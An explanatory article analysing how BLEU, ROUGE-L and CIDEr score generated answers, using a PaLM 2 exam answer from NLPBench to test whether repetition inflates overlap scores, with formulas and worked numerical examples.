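# Why BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr can reward repetitive wrong answers from language models

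## How generated answers are scored against a reference

BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr are formulas for scoring computer-generated text. Each compares the generated text with one or more texts that people wrote for the same purpose, counts the words or word sequences they share, and turns the count into a score. The scoring is fast and cheap, and nobody has to read the output. None of the formulas checks whether the text is true. Researchers first used them to score translations, summaries and image captions. In about 2016 they began using them to score answers to questions, where the lack of a truth check matters much more.

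Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *NLPBench*, when they tested five language models, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 378 questions from Yale University final exams in natural language processing. One question presents four short paragraphs and asks which relations from rhetorical structure theory they illustrate. The theory describes how parts of a text relate to each other. For example, a sentence may elaborate on the one before it, restate it, or concede a point. The third paragraph says that a well-groomed car reflects its owner, and then repeats the point in other words. The expected answer is "1. Elaboration; 2. Concession; 3. Restatement; 4. Antithesis". PaLM 2 answered "1. Location, Elaboration; 2. Condition, Elaboration; 3. Elaboration, Elaboration, Elaboration, Elaboration".

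This answer is mostly wrong. "Elaboration" is right for the first paragraph, where PaLM 2 also put "Location", but the second and third items are wrong and the fourth is missing. "Elaboration" appears six times in the answer and only once in the expected answer. PaLM 2 had notably higher BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr scores than the other models, yet it answered fewer short-answer questions correctly than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Song and colleagues attributed this mismatch to answers like this one, arguing that the model repeats concepts and that the repetition raises its scores. But the figure showing the answer doesn't give its score or the score it would get with the repeats removed, so it illustrates the claim without testing it. A test has to examine each metric's formula separately, because the three treat a repeated word differently.

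### Counting shared words

BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr measure how much a generated answer, the *candidate*, overlaps with a human-written answer, the *reference*. Song and colleagues call them "text relevance" metrics, but "overlap metrics" is a plainer name. A program first splits both answers into *tokens*, usually words, numbers and punctuation marks. An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive tokens, so a unigram is one token and a bigram is two consecutive tokens.

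Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris is the French capital". A model's answer, the candidate, is "Lyon is the capital". Three of the candidate's four tokens ("is", "the" and "capital") occur in the five-token reference. *Precision* is the share of the candidate that matches the reference, here 3/4. *Recall* is the share of the reference that the candidate matches, here 3/5. Bigrams are harder to match. Only one of the candidate's three bigrams, "is the", is among the reference's four, so bigram precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/4.

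Either number on its own is easy to push up. The one-word answer "Paris" has a perfect precision of 1. A candidate that rambles for a page and includes the reference sentence somewhere has a perfect recall of 1. The *F-measure* combines precision *P* and recall *R* in a weighted harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

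A β above 1 gives recall more weight than precision, and β = 1 weights them equally, which gives the F1 score. "Lyon is the capital" has an F1 of 0.67. "Paris", with precision 1 and recall 1/5, has an F1 of 0.33. The wrong answer scores twice as high as the right one because it shares more words with the reference sentence.

These definitions don't specify how to count a token that the candidate repeats. If "capital" occurs once in the reference and six times in the candidate, a program could credit all six occurrences or only one, and the claim about PaLM 2 depends entirely on that choice.

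### Origins in translation, summaries and captions

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", in their 2002 paper *BLEU*. Human evaluation of machine translation could take weeks or months, but developers wanted to know the effect of their changes every day. BLEU measures how close a machine translation is to professional human ones, preferably several for each sentence, since most sentences have more than one good translation. It builds on precision and adds a penalty for candidates that are too short. To test the metric, the team scored translations of the same Chinese news stories by three commercial programs and two human translators. BLEU ranked the five in the same order as a panel of ten native English speakers did.

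Two years later, Lin's *ROUGE* did something similar for summaries. Even a simple manual evaluation at the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, where research groups compared their summarization systems, would have taken more than 3,000 hours of work. ROUGE mainly measures recall, which is how much of a human summary the machine's summary recovers. One of its metrics, ROUGE-L, uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of tokens that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

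CIDEr dates from 2014 and is for image captions. By then caption researchers had already borrowed BLEU and ROUGE, and Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, objected that both agreed only weakly with human judgment. Their alternative measures how close a caption comes to the consensus of many people describing the same picture, and it gives less weight to n-grams that turn up all over the dataset. They found five descriptions per image too few to establish how most people would describe it, so they collected 50 for each of 1,500 images. (Song and colleagues describe CIDEr as accounting for synonyms and scene graphs, which are diagrams of the objects in a caption and how they relate. The formula that Vedantam and colleagues give contains neither. Scene graphs belong to another caption metric, SPICE, as Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age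 of Multimodal LLMs*, explain.)

Each NLPBench question has only one ground-truth answer. This is workable, though not ideal, for BLEU and ROUGE-L. But CIDEr was meant to measure how well an answer matches the consensus among several people's answers, which a single reference can't provide.

### The move to answers

Question answering adopted overlap metrics when datasets began to ask for answers in free wording. *MS MARCO* (2016) paired Bing users' questions with human-written answers. *S-Net* (2017) says the official scoring tool used BLEU and ROUGE-L because those answers need not be passages copied from a web page. *MS MARCO* scored numeric answers with accuracy and precision-recall measures, and long textual answers with metrics like ROUGE-L.

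*The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (2017) followed with questions about books and film scripts. It scored generated answers against two references per question, using ROUGE-L, two versions of BLEU, and METEOR, an overlap metric that also matches word stems and synonyms. *Commonsense for Generative Multi-Hop Question Answering Tasks* (2018) added CIDEr because it emphasizes annotator consensus, although two references are few for measuring consensus. Ready-made software probably helped these metrics spread. *Learning to Ask* (2017), for example, scored machine-written questions with a package released for image captions.

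BLEU and ROUGE-L come from translation and summarization, where a text can still be useful with one wrong word, but one wrong word often makes an answer useless. *KPQA* (2020) gives an example from MS MARCO. The question is how many steps a hypothesis test involves. The reference is "Four steps are involved in a hypothesis test," and the candidate is "There are seven steps involved in a hypothesis test." Seven of the candidate's nine words occur in the reference, so it scores 0.778 on BLEU-1, which counts only single words. It scores 0.713 on ROUGE-L. Human judges gave it 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. Treating numeric answers separately therefore did not help when the number was part of a sentence.

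Scoring has the same weakness on yes-or-no questions. *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task* (2018) compares "The radiation of wireless routers has an impact on people" with the same sentence using "no impact" instead of "an impact". The two sentences contradict each other but share nine of their ten words. A wrong word lowers the score more when the answer is short. NarrativeQA answers average 4.73 words, according to *Multi-style Generative Reading Comprehension* (2019), so one wrong word loses about a fifth of the possible unigram matches. The candidate still keeps the other four fifths, even if that word makes the answer false.

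These examples show that a wrong answer can score well by copying the phrasing of the right one. None of them involves repetition, so any effect of repetition would be additional.

### One answer or a whole test set

Papineni and colleagues, who invented BLEU, wrote that it "only needs to match human judgment when averaged over a test corpus", meaning the whole collection of texts in the test. They did not promise that it would grade single sentences correctly. In their example, a system produces the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" where every reference happens to read "economy of East Asia", and the system gets a much lower BLEU score as a result. They expected such accidents to cancel out over many sentences, because the metric treats all systems alike and the references come from translators with different styles.

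Lin tested ROUGE similarly, by comparing each system's average score with its average human rating. He also argued that ROUGE-L can work reliably on single sentences, but he supported this with a made-up example. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5. This ranks the two sentences correctly, but 0.5 still seems too high for a sentence that swaps the killer and the victim.

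Random scoring errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but systematic ones do not. If a model repeats itself in answer after answer, and repetition raises the score, the errors all push its score up and a larger test set will not remove them. The claim about PaLM 2 would therefore matter if it were true, because it concerns the ranking of whole systems, which is what the metrics were made for.

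The original form of BLEU pools a system's answers instead of averaging their scores. It adds up the matching n-grams over the entire corpus and divides by the number of n-grams in all the candidates. Suppose a model gives two answers, one of a single word that matches and one of thirty words of which three match. The average of the two precisions is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, but the pooled precision is 4/31, or about 0.13. Pooling gives longer answers more weight, so when a model repeats itself at length, its most repetitive answers count the most.

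The official MS MARCO tool averaged ROUGE-L over questions but pooled BLEU across them. *S-Net* argues that answers should be judged individually, so it focuses mainly on ROUGE-L. In discussing their relevance scores, Song and colleagues do not say whether they averaged or pooled BLEU. With either method, a system's total score does not show the effect of any single answer.

### How widely researchers still use them

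*Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, November 2025) reviewed 314 papers from 15 publication venues and found 71 automatic metrics. Five of them (BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE) have been far more common than the rest since 2015, although the share of word-matching metrics has fallen in recent years. The popularity of these five does not reflect their accuracy. On one set of captions rated by experts, the rank correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.31 for BLEU-4 (which counts n-grams of up to four tokens), 0.32 for ROUGE and 0.44 for CIDEr, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Polos, a newer metric trained on human ratings, reached 0.56.

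The largest count for text generation more broadly is in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), for which Yang, Feldhus and colleagues used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. BLEU appears in 2,384 of them, about one in six, ROUGE in 1,838 and CIDEr in 247. The ROUGE figure covers all its variants, so the number for ROUGE-L alone must be lower. Even in translation, the task it was designed for, BLEU's use fell from 88.6% of papers in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025. The share of text-generation papers using LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade another model's answers, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Yang and colleagues found that researchers mostly add newer metrics and keep reporting BLEU and ROUGE.

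Question answering is somewhat different because much of it relies on exact match, which gives credit only when the candidate is identical to the reference. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% used exact match for at least part of their scoring. LLM judges appeared in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. "Soft match", the category closest to overlap metrics, gives partial credit against a fixed correct answer and appeared in 20.9%. In NLPBench, Song and colleagues likewise compared the models mainly on accuracy and computed overlap scores as an extra. The disagreement between the two led them to look at PaLM 2's answers.

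## BLEU: clipped word matches and the penalty for short answers

BLEU counts the six copies of "Elaboration" in PaLM 2's answer as one match, because the reference has only one. Papineni and colleagues wrote this rule because translation programs sometimes repeated likely words far too often. In their example, the candidate is "the" repeated seven times, and one of the references is "The cat is on the mat". Every word in the candidate occurs in that reference, so plain precision is 7/7.

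Their remedy was *clipping*, which credits an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice in the sentence about the cat (ignoring capitals), so precision drops to 2/7. For n-grams of length *n*, clipped precision is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in candidate},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference}\big)}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in candidate}}$$

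where the sum runs over the different n-grams *g* in the candidate. Clipping changes only the numerator. A surplus copy earns nothing there but still adds one to the denominator, so it lowers unigram precision exactly as much as an unrelated wrong word would.

### From matches to a score

BLEU usually combines clipped precision for n-grams of one, two, three and four tokens. The longer n-grams test word order and also lower the score of repetitive text, because a pair like "the the" almost never occurs in a reference. Papineni and colleagues found that precision fell roughly exponentially as *n* grew, so single words would dominate an ordinary average. They used the geometric mean instead, which is the fourth root of the product of the four precisions.

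Precision takes no account of what the candidate leaves out. The *brevity penalty* makes up for this. For a candidate of length *c* and a reference of length *r*,

$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{BLEU-4} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

BLEU-1 counts only single-token matches, and BLEU-2 counts matches of one and two tokens. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100. After the penalty for short answers, a candidate with 80% of the reference's length keeps 78% of its score, and one with half the length keeps 37%. The one-word answer "Paris", scored against the five-word reference "Paris is the French capital", keeps less than 2%. BLEU has no separate penalty for long candidates because their extra tokens already reduce precision.

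### Scoring PaLM 2's answer

Without punctuation, PaLM 2's answer to the rhetorical-relations question has 11 tokens and the reference has 8. Keeping only one "Elaboration" after the "3" would shorten the answer to 8 tokens. Without clipping, 9 of the 11 tokens match in the full answer and 6 of 8 in the shortened one, so the repeats raise unigram precision from 0.75 to 0.82. With clipping, only "1", "2", "3" and one "Elaboration" count as matches in either version, so the repeats lower precision from 0.50 (4/8) to 0.36 (4/11).

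Even without clipping, the repeats lower the score once bigrams count. Unclipped BLEU-2 would be 0.29 with the repeats and 0.33 without them, because the answer shares only the bigram "Elaboration 2" with the reference and each repeat adds another bigram that matches nothing. Similarly, Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) found in *BLEU Deconstructed* that dropping clipping barely changed BLEU's agreement with human rankings of translated sentences (the rank correlation was 0.2116 with clipping and 0.2102 without it). They had expected a translation system tuned on unclipped BLEU to overproduce common words, but it didn't, apparently because the longer n-grams prevented it.

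The punctuation-free answer has a BLEU-4 score of zero, with or without the repeats, because no three tokens in a row match and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. This happens often with single sentences. Evaluators avoid it by *smoothing*, which replaces zero counts with small positive numbers or adds to the counts. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compared seven smoothing methods on translations into English. All seven improved the rank correlation with human judgments of single sentences, from 0.165 to between 0.224 and 0.236.

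Three of their methods give the punctuation-free answer quite different scores. One replaces a zero count with 0.1. Another, from the official scoring tool of the US standards institute NIST, replaces the first zero with 1/2 and the next with 1/4. The third, add-one smoothing, adds 1 to both the match count and the total count for bigrams and longer n-grams.

| How the program computes BLEU-4 | PaLM 2's answer | Same answer, three repeats removed |
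|---|---|---|
| Punctuation kept, no smoothing | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Punctuation removed, no smoothing | 0 | 0 |
| Punctuation removed, 0.1 for zero counts | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Punctuation removed, NIST smoothing | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Punctuation removed, add-one smoothing | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Repetition never raises the BLEU score in this table. Song and colleagues were therefore wrong about BLEU in this example, because PaLM 2 would have scored higher if it had repeated itself less.

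In the first row, the answer has 21 tokens and the reference has 15, counting each punctuation mark as a separate token. The four clipped precisions are 9/21, 7/20, 3/19 and 1/18. Eight of the nine matching tokens are numbers, periods and semicolons, and the only four-token match, "Elaboration ; 2 .", is mostly list formatting. The answer "Elaboration, Concession, Restatement, Antithesis" names all four relations correctly and in order, but it has no matching bigram and scores zero without smoothing.

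So the score depends heavily on how the program splits the text (tokenization). Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, processed the output of one translation system and its references in several common ways and found that scores over whole test sets differed by up to 1.8 points out of 100. The effect can be much larger for a single short text. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020), a study of automatic comments for computer code, has an example where tokenization changes the score by more than 15 points on one version of BLEU and nearly 40 on another.

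Software for scoring image captions often removes punctuation. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) presents a large caption dataset and an evaluation server, which removes punctuation before computing BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr-D. Song and colleagues do not name the program they used for BLEU when they discuss their scores. If it had removed punctuation, PaLM 2 would have received no credit for its semicolons.

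### When repetition pays

Repetition can still raise BLEU when the candidate is shorter than the reference. Suppose the question is why a bridge collapsed, and the 12-word reference is "The bridge collapsed because winds made its deck twist until cables snapped". A model answers only "the bridge collapsed because". This gives no reason, but all four words and all the longer n-grams match the reference. If the model repeats the fragment, the n-grams that span two copies, such as "because the", match nothing in the reference.

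| Copies | Words | Geometric mean of precisions | Brevity penalty | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

The second copy cuts precision to about a third of its previous value but more than quadruples the brevity penalty's multiplier, so the score rises by half. The third copy brings the candidate up to the reference's length and hardly changes the score. From the fourth copy on, the brevity penalty no longer applies, and each copy only lowers precision.

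The extra copies contribute no matches, since clipping credits each word of the fragment once. Four copies of the word "banana" after the first fragment would produce the same 0.21. BLEU is rewarding length here, and repetition is just an easy way for a model to get it. The formula for BLEU-1 makes this plain. With a fixed number of matches *M*, the score of a candidate no longer than the reference is

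$$\text{BLEU-1} = \frac{M}{c}\,e^{\,1-r/c}, \qquad \frac{d \ln \text{BLEU-1}}{dc} = \frac{r-c}{c^2}$$

The derivative is positive while *c* is smaller than *r*, so any filler raises the score until the candidate is as long as the reference. With BLEU-4 the best length is slightly shorter, because filler lowers the precision for four n-gram lengths at once. In the bridge example the best length is ten words, which scores 0.215. It would still be ten words with a different number of matches, if at least one four-word sequence matches.

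PaLM 2's answer was outside this range. Without the three repeats, it is exactly as long as the reference, whether or not punctuation counts, so the repeats did not reduce any penalty for short answers.

### Repeated words that do match

Clipping removes credit only for copies of a word beyond the number in the reference. If a reference names "Elaboration" for three of its four paragraphs, BLEU credits three copies of it wherever they appear in the answer. Function words and punctuation recur in almost every reference that isn't very short, which is why PaLM 2 got credit for all three of its periods. Repeated words are especially likely to earn credit in exam answers written as lists, because the same few labels may apply to many items.

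Using several references can let more repeated words count as matches, because BLEU clips each n-gram at its highest count in any single reference. In a well-known example from Papineni and colleagues, a candidate sentence about a guide to action for the military contains "the" three times. The first reference uses "the" once and would support only one match, but the second uses it four times, so all three count.

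A model can also get credit for repeating a meaning in different words, each matching a different reference. Papineni and colleagues give the candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" with three references: "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". The candidate's unigram precision is 5/5, though only two of its four bigrams match. They used this example to explain why BLEU doesn't measure recall over all the references together, which would favor this kind of answer.

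Adding references also raises the scores of genuine translations and captions. Post reports that a second reference raised one English-to-Finnish system's BLEU score from 22.04 to 25.25. When Chen and colleagues scored captions written by people, BLEU-4 averaged 0.217 with five references per image and 0.471 with forty. NLPBench has one reference per question, so differences between references could not have raised PaLM 2's score.

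Extra references also complicate the brevity penalty, because the formula needs a single reference length. Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues, in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, list three choices: the reference length closest to the candidate's (the original definition), the shortest, or the average. Under the original definition, even shortening a candidate can remove its penalty. With references of 4 and 12 words, a nine-word candidate is closer to the longer one and loses 28% of its score. Lengthening it to 12 words removes the penalty, but so does cutting it to seven, because the four-word reference is then closer.

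### How smoothing changes the incentive

A single correct word, repeated, has no matching bigrams, so unsmoothed BLEU-4 gives it zero however many copies there are. With add-one smoothing, repetition can raise the score. For the reference "Paris is the French capital", the answer "capital" scores 0.018 under Chen and Cherry's formula, while "capital capital capital" scores 0.25, more than thirteen times as much. Repeating "Paris" three times produces the same gain. Again, most of the gain comes from the smaller brevity penalty on the longer answer.

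Smoothing also strengthens the effect in the bridge example. Answers with one, two, three and four copies would score 0.14, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.21, so the third copy now raises the score slightly too.

Smoothing does not always favor longer text. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, found that systems tuned to raise BLEU with add-one smoothing tended to produce translations that were too short. Smoothing raises the precisions as if the reference had one more matching n-gram, but leaves the brevity penalty unchanged. The penalty therefore matters less than in ordinary BLEU, and a system can sometimes score higher by leaving out words it is unsure of. One of their fixes adds 1 to the reference length too. Whether smoothing favors long or short text thus depends on what a system could add or drop. An empty answer, or a very short one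 with a single chance match, has little precision to lose, so padding is more likely to raise its score.

### When long answers pay for short ones

The original BLEU adds up lengths as well as matches across the whole test set, then computes a single brevity penalty from the total lengths. Papineni and colleagues wanted to allow some freedom in the length of each sentence, and they worried that separate penalties would punish small deviations in short sentences too harshly. As a result, one overlong answer can cancel the penalty for another that is too short.

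Suppose a test has two questions, each with a 12-word reference. A model answers the first with a matching four-word fragment and the second with the exact reference. If it then adds four repeated words to the second answer, with no further matches, that answer's BLEU-4 falls from 1 to 0.72, but the pooled BLEU-4 for both questions rises from 0.61 to 0.62.

Chiang and colleagues found this weakness in real translation systems. They let one system drop whole sentences, and it deleted 8 to 10% of its input without a significant fall in BLEU. In another test, a system trained on mixed news and weblog text did worse on each genre than systems trained for that genre. It still scored one BLEU point higher on the two genres combined, because it wrote relatively more words for the news, where the references were short, and fewer for the weblogs. They proposed counting each candidate's length only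 up to the length of its reference. With this change, the extra words in the two-question example would lower the pooled score from 0.61 to 0.46.

Averaging the scores of individual answers also closes this loophole, and it may track quality better. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, compared the two methods on recent translation systems. Averaged BLEU had a correlation of 0.776 with ratings based on translation errors, compared with 0.425 for pooled BLEU. Chen and Cherry's older data showed a much smaller gap on translations into English, with correlations of 0.766 for the best average and 0.720 for pooled BLEU, and identical rank correlations, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Of 345 recent translation papers that Cavalin and colleagues checked, 341 reported BLEU, but only 10 stated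 how they had combined the scores.

Because of pooling, repetition could have raised PaLM 2's overall score if its other answers were too short. Differences in answer length could also explain its lead without any repetition. On short-answer questions without shared context, and with no worked examples in the prompt, PaLM 2 had a BLEU score of 10.89 out of 100, GPT-4 had 6.47 and GPT-3.5 had 5.83. With worked examples and a system prompt, GPT-4 was slightly ahead of PaLM 2, at 9.94 to 9.47. Chat models often explain their answers, and BLEU treats the explanation as unmatched words. If a model reproduced the reference for the rhetorical-relations question exactly and then added 60 tokens of sound explanation, its BLEU-4 would be 0.18, just below the 0.19 of PaLM 2's wrong answer. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote more than PaLM 2 did, that could account for much of the gap. Comparing the lengths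 of the models' answers with those of the references would be a quick check.

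## ROUGE-L: the longest common subsequence and repeated lists

ROUGE-L has no brevity penalty, so padding a short answer with filler never raises it. Against the 12-word reference about the bridge, one to four copies of "the bridge collapsed because" score 0.50, 0.40, 0.33 and 0.29, whereas the second copy raised BLEU-4 by half. But repetition can raise ROUGE-L when a candidate has the right words in the wrong order. ROUGE-L counts the reference's words that occur in the candidate in the same order, however far apart they are, so a second copy can supply words that were out of order in the first.

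### Finding the longest common subsequence

A *subsequence* of a text is what remains after deleting some of its tokens and keeping the rest in order. "Paris the capital" is a subsequence of "Paris is the French capital", but "capital the Paris" is not. The longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest one that two texts share. Two texts can have several of equal length, but ROUGE-L uses only the length.

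Trying every subsequence would be hopeless, since a text of 20 tokens has more than a million of them. Programs use *dynamic programming* instead, which solves the problem for the first few tokens of each text and builds up from there. Let *c(i, j)* be the LCS length for the first *i* tokens of the candidate *y* and the first *j* tokens of the reference *x*. It is zero if *i* or *j* is zero, and otherwise

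$$c(i,j) = \begin{cases} c(i-1,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{if } y_i = x_j \\ \max\big(c(i-1,\,j),\; c(i,\,j-1)\big) & \text{if } y_i \ne x_j \end{cases}$$

If the two last tokens are equal, they add one to the best result for everything before them. If they differ, at least one of them is of no use, and the program keeps the better of the two results that leave one out. For the wrong answer "Lyon is the capital", the table looks like this:

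| | Paris | is | the | French | capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lyon** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **is** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **the** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **capital** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The bottom right cell gives the length of the longest common subsequence, which is 3 for "is the capital". The gap where the reference has "French" does not reduce this length. The table has one cell for each pair of tokens, so computation time grows with the product of the two lengths, but it is trivial for exam answers.

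### From a length to a score

For an LCS of length *L*, a reference of length *m* and a candidate of length *n*, precision is *L/n* and recall is *L/m*. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\frac{L}{n}\cdot\frac{L}{m}}{\frac{L}{n}+\frac{L}{m}} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

"Lyon is the capital" again scores 0.67 (6/9). The correct answer, "The French capital is Paris", scores only 0.60, even though it uses the same five words as the reference. Its LCS, "the French capital", has three tokens, as does the wrong answer's, but the correct answer is one token longer, which lowers its score.

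With a general β, the formula becomes

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,L}{n+\beta^2 m}$$

The reference's length *m* is fixed, so a larger β makes the candidate's length *n* matter less. As β grows without limit, the score approaches *L/m*, which is recall alone. Extra words then cost nothing at all. (β is also the ratio of recall to precision at which equal small gains in either are worth the same. Lin and Och, in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence and Skip-Bigram*, give this ratio upside down.)

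Early versions of Lin's scoring program reported only recall. This was safe at the Document Understanding Conference because summaries had a length limit, so nobody could gain by writing more. Lin (2005) explains in *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* that he added precision and the F-measure for uses without such a limit. The default F-measure weights recall and precision equally, which makes it F1.

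Image captioning usually uses a different setting, β = 1.2, which favors recall, according to Chen and colleagues. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) thinks this value came from an apparent mix-up of two options in Lin's program. One sets the balance between precision and recall, and the other, for which Lin suggests 1.2, belongs to a different metric, ROUGE-W.

These settings can change a ROUGE-L score by more than the difference between top models. Grusky scored a simple summarizer, which copies the first three sentences of a news article, under several of them. Compared with F1, β = 1.2 raised its ROUGE-L score by 1.21 points out of 100, and recall alone raised it by 9.92. The top five models on the same dataset differed by 0.53 points on average. Only 5% of the 2,834 papers he reviewed listed their ROUGE settings.

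When there are several references, the formulas in Lin and Och and in Chen and colleagues take the highest recall and the highest precision separately, so the two can come from different references. Suppose the references are "no" and "it does not harm people", and the candidate is "no it does harm people". Recall is 1 against the first reference and precision is 0.8 against the second, for a combined F1 of 0.89. Neither reference alone would give an F1 above 0.80, and the candidate contradicts the second one. NLPBench uses single references, so its recall and precision can't come from different ones.

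### Scoring PaLM 2's answer

Without punctuation, the LCS of PaLM 2's answer and the reference is "1 Elaboration 2 3". With *L* = 4, *m* = 8 and *n* = 11, F1 is 8/19, or 0.42. Removing the last three repeats of "Elaboration" shortens the answer to 8 tokens but doesn't change the LCS, so recall stays at 0.50 and F1 rises to 0.50.

| Tokens counted | LCS | Recall | F1 of PaLM 2's answer | F1 without the three repeats |
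|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, numbers and punctuation | 9 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Words and numbers | 4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Words only | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The repeats lower F1 in every row. No other β would make them raise the score, because the three repeats increase *n* without increasing *L*. The most favorable setting for PaLM 2 is recall alone, where the repeats don't change the score. So Song and colleagues were wrong about ROUGE-L in this example too.

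The table also shows that little of the score comes from content. Three of the four matches in the middle row are item numbers. An answer with four items numbered 1 to 4, all with wrong labels, would score 0.50, more than PaLM 2 scored with one correct label.

PaLM 2 nevertheless had a large lead on ROUGE-L. The table below gives the results for short-answer questions without shared context, all with a system prompt. (The ROUGE-L scores, out of 100, cover only the questions with a unique answer.)

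| Model | Accuracy, no worked examples | Accuracy, with examples | ROUGE-L, no worked examples | ROUGE-L, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 37.10% | 38.71% | 25.66 | 24.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.90% | 54.84% | 8.69 | 17.01 |
| GPT-4 | 79.03% | 79.03% | 14.31 | 20.17 |

Adding worked examples to the prompt nearly doubled GPT-3.5's ROUGE-L score, while its accuracy fell by eight points. GPT-4's score rose by about six points with no change in accuracy. The examples probably showed the models how to answer briefly and in the expected form. If so, much of PaLM 2's lead without examples came from its answers looking more like the references, which they can do without repetition.

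Length alone can have an effect this large, as it can with BLEU. On the rhetorical-relations question, a perfect answer followed by 23 unmatched words of explanation has an F1 of 0.41, just below PaLM 2's 0.42.

Some of the other scores are too low to accept without checking. On questions with shared context and no worked examples or system prompt, GPT-3.5 was right 75.38% of the time, but its ROUGE-L score was 0.48 out of 100. As an F1 score, that is about one matching token for every 417 tokens in the answer and reference combined. Very long answers compared with very short references could produce this score, but so could a scoring error.

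### When extra words raise the score

In one of Lin and Och's examples, the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the candidate is "the gunman police killed". The candidate contains both halves of the reference but in the wrong order, so the LCS can include only one of them, and F1 is 0.50. Repeating the candidate's first two words at the end gives "the gunman police killed the gunman", which contains the whole reference in order. The LCS rises from 2 to 4 words, and F1 rises to 0.80.

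Whether an addition pays depends on how many of the new tokens are useful. Suppose a candidate gains *k* tokens and the LCS grows by Δ. Then F1 rises if

$$\frac{2(L+\Delta)}{m+n+k} > \frac{2L}{m+n} \iff \Delta\,(m+n) > kL \iff \frac{\Delta}{k} > \frac{L}{m+n} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

Adding tokens to an answer raises its F1 only if the share of them that extend the LCS is more than half the current score. The break-even point is one token in ten at an F1 of 0.2 and four in ten at 0.8, so a bad answer gains from extra words much more easily than a good one. Even common words such as "the" and "of" count if they extend the LCS.

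For other values of β, the threshold is *F*<sub>β</sub>/(1 + β²). With β = 1.2 and a score of 0.2, the score rises if one in twelve added tokens extends the LCS. With recall alone, the threshold is zero, so any addition that extends the LCS raises the score.

The condition explains why repeating a wrong explanation can raise its ROUGE-L score. Suppose the reference is "the lake froze because the temperature dropped", and a model reverses cause and effect, answering "the temperature dropped because the lake froze". The LCS is three tokens long, such as "the lake froze", and F1 is 6/14, or 0.43. If the model writes the sentence twice, the LCS includes "the lake froze" from the first copy and "the temperature dropped" from the second. It is then six tokens long, and F1 rises to 12/21, or 0.57.

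A third copy would add the last missing word, "because", and bring recall to 1. But only one of its seven tokens (0.14) would lengthen the common subsequence, which is below the threshold of 0.29, so F1 would fall to 0.50. The second and third copies don't make the answer any more correct.

Repetition can raise ROUGE-L more when references are long, because a single copy of a short answer can cover only a small part of them. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) reports that copying the question five times outscored a real question-answering system on a set of questions with paragraph-length answers.

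### Repeating a list

The effect is easiest to see with lists. Suppose the reference is A B C D and the candidate is D C B A, the same items in reverse. Any two items are in the wrong order, so the LCS is one item long. Each further copy of the candidate's list adds one item to the LCS, until it includes all four.

| Copies | Tokens | LCS | Recall | F1 | F-measure with β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
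| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

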